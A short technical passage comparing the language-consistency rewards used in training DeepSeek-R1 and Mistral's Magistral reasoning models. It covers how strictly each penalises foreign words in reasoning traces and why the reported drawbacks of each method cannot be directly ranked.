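R1's language reward is much stricter than Mistral's, the only other one with a published weight. Under R1's reward, a trace in which 10% of the words are foreign loses 0.1, as much as Magistral loses for writing the whole trace in the wrong language. The same trace would probably lose nothing under Mistral's check, because the classifier would still identify the main language. In the simplified model of Llama's drift, Mistral's reward can favour a complete switch to English, but R1's never does, however much the switch raises accuracy.

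The reported drawbacks can't be used to rank the methods. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the same small model trained with and without the reward, which isolates the reward's effect. Mistral compares one model's scores across languages, so its figure includes any weakness the model already had in French or Chinese. Xiaomi's objection concerns whether the penalty can be made to work at all. It arose on Chinese questions with formulas and code, where counting English words is least reliable.
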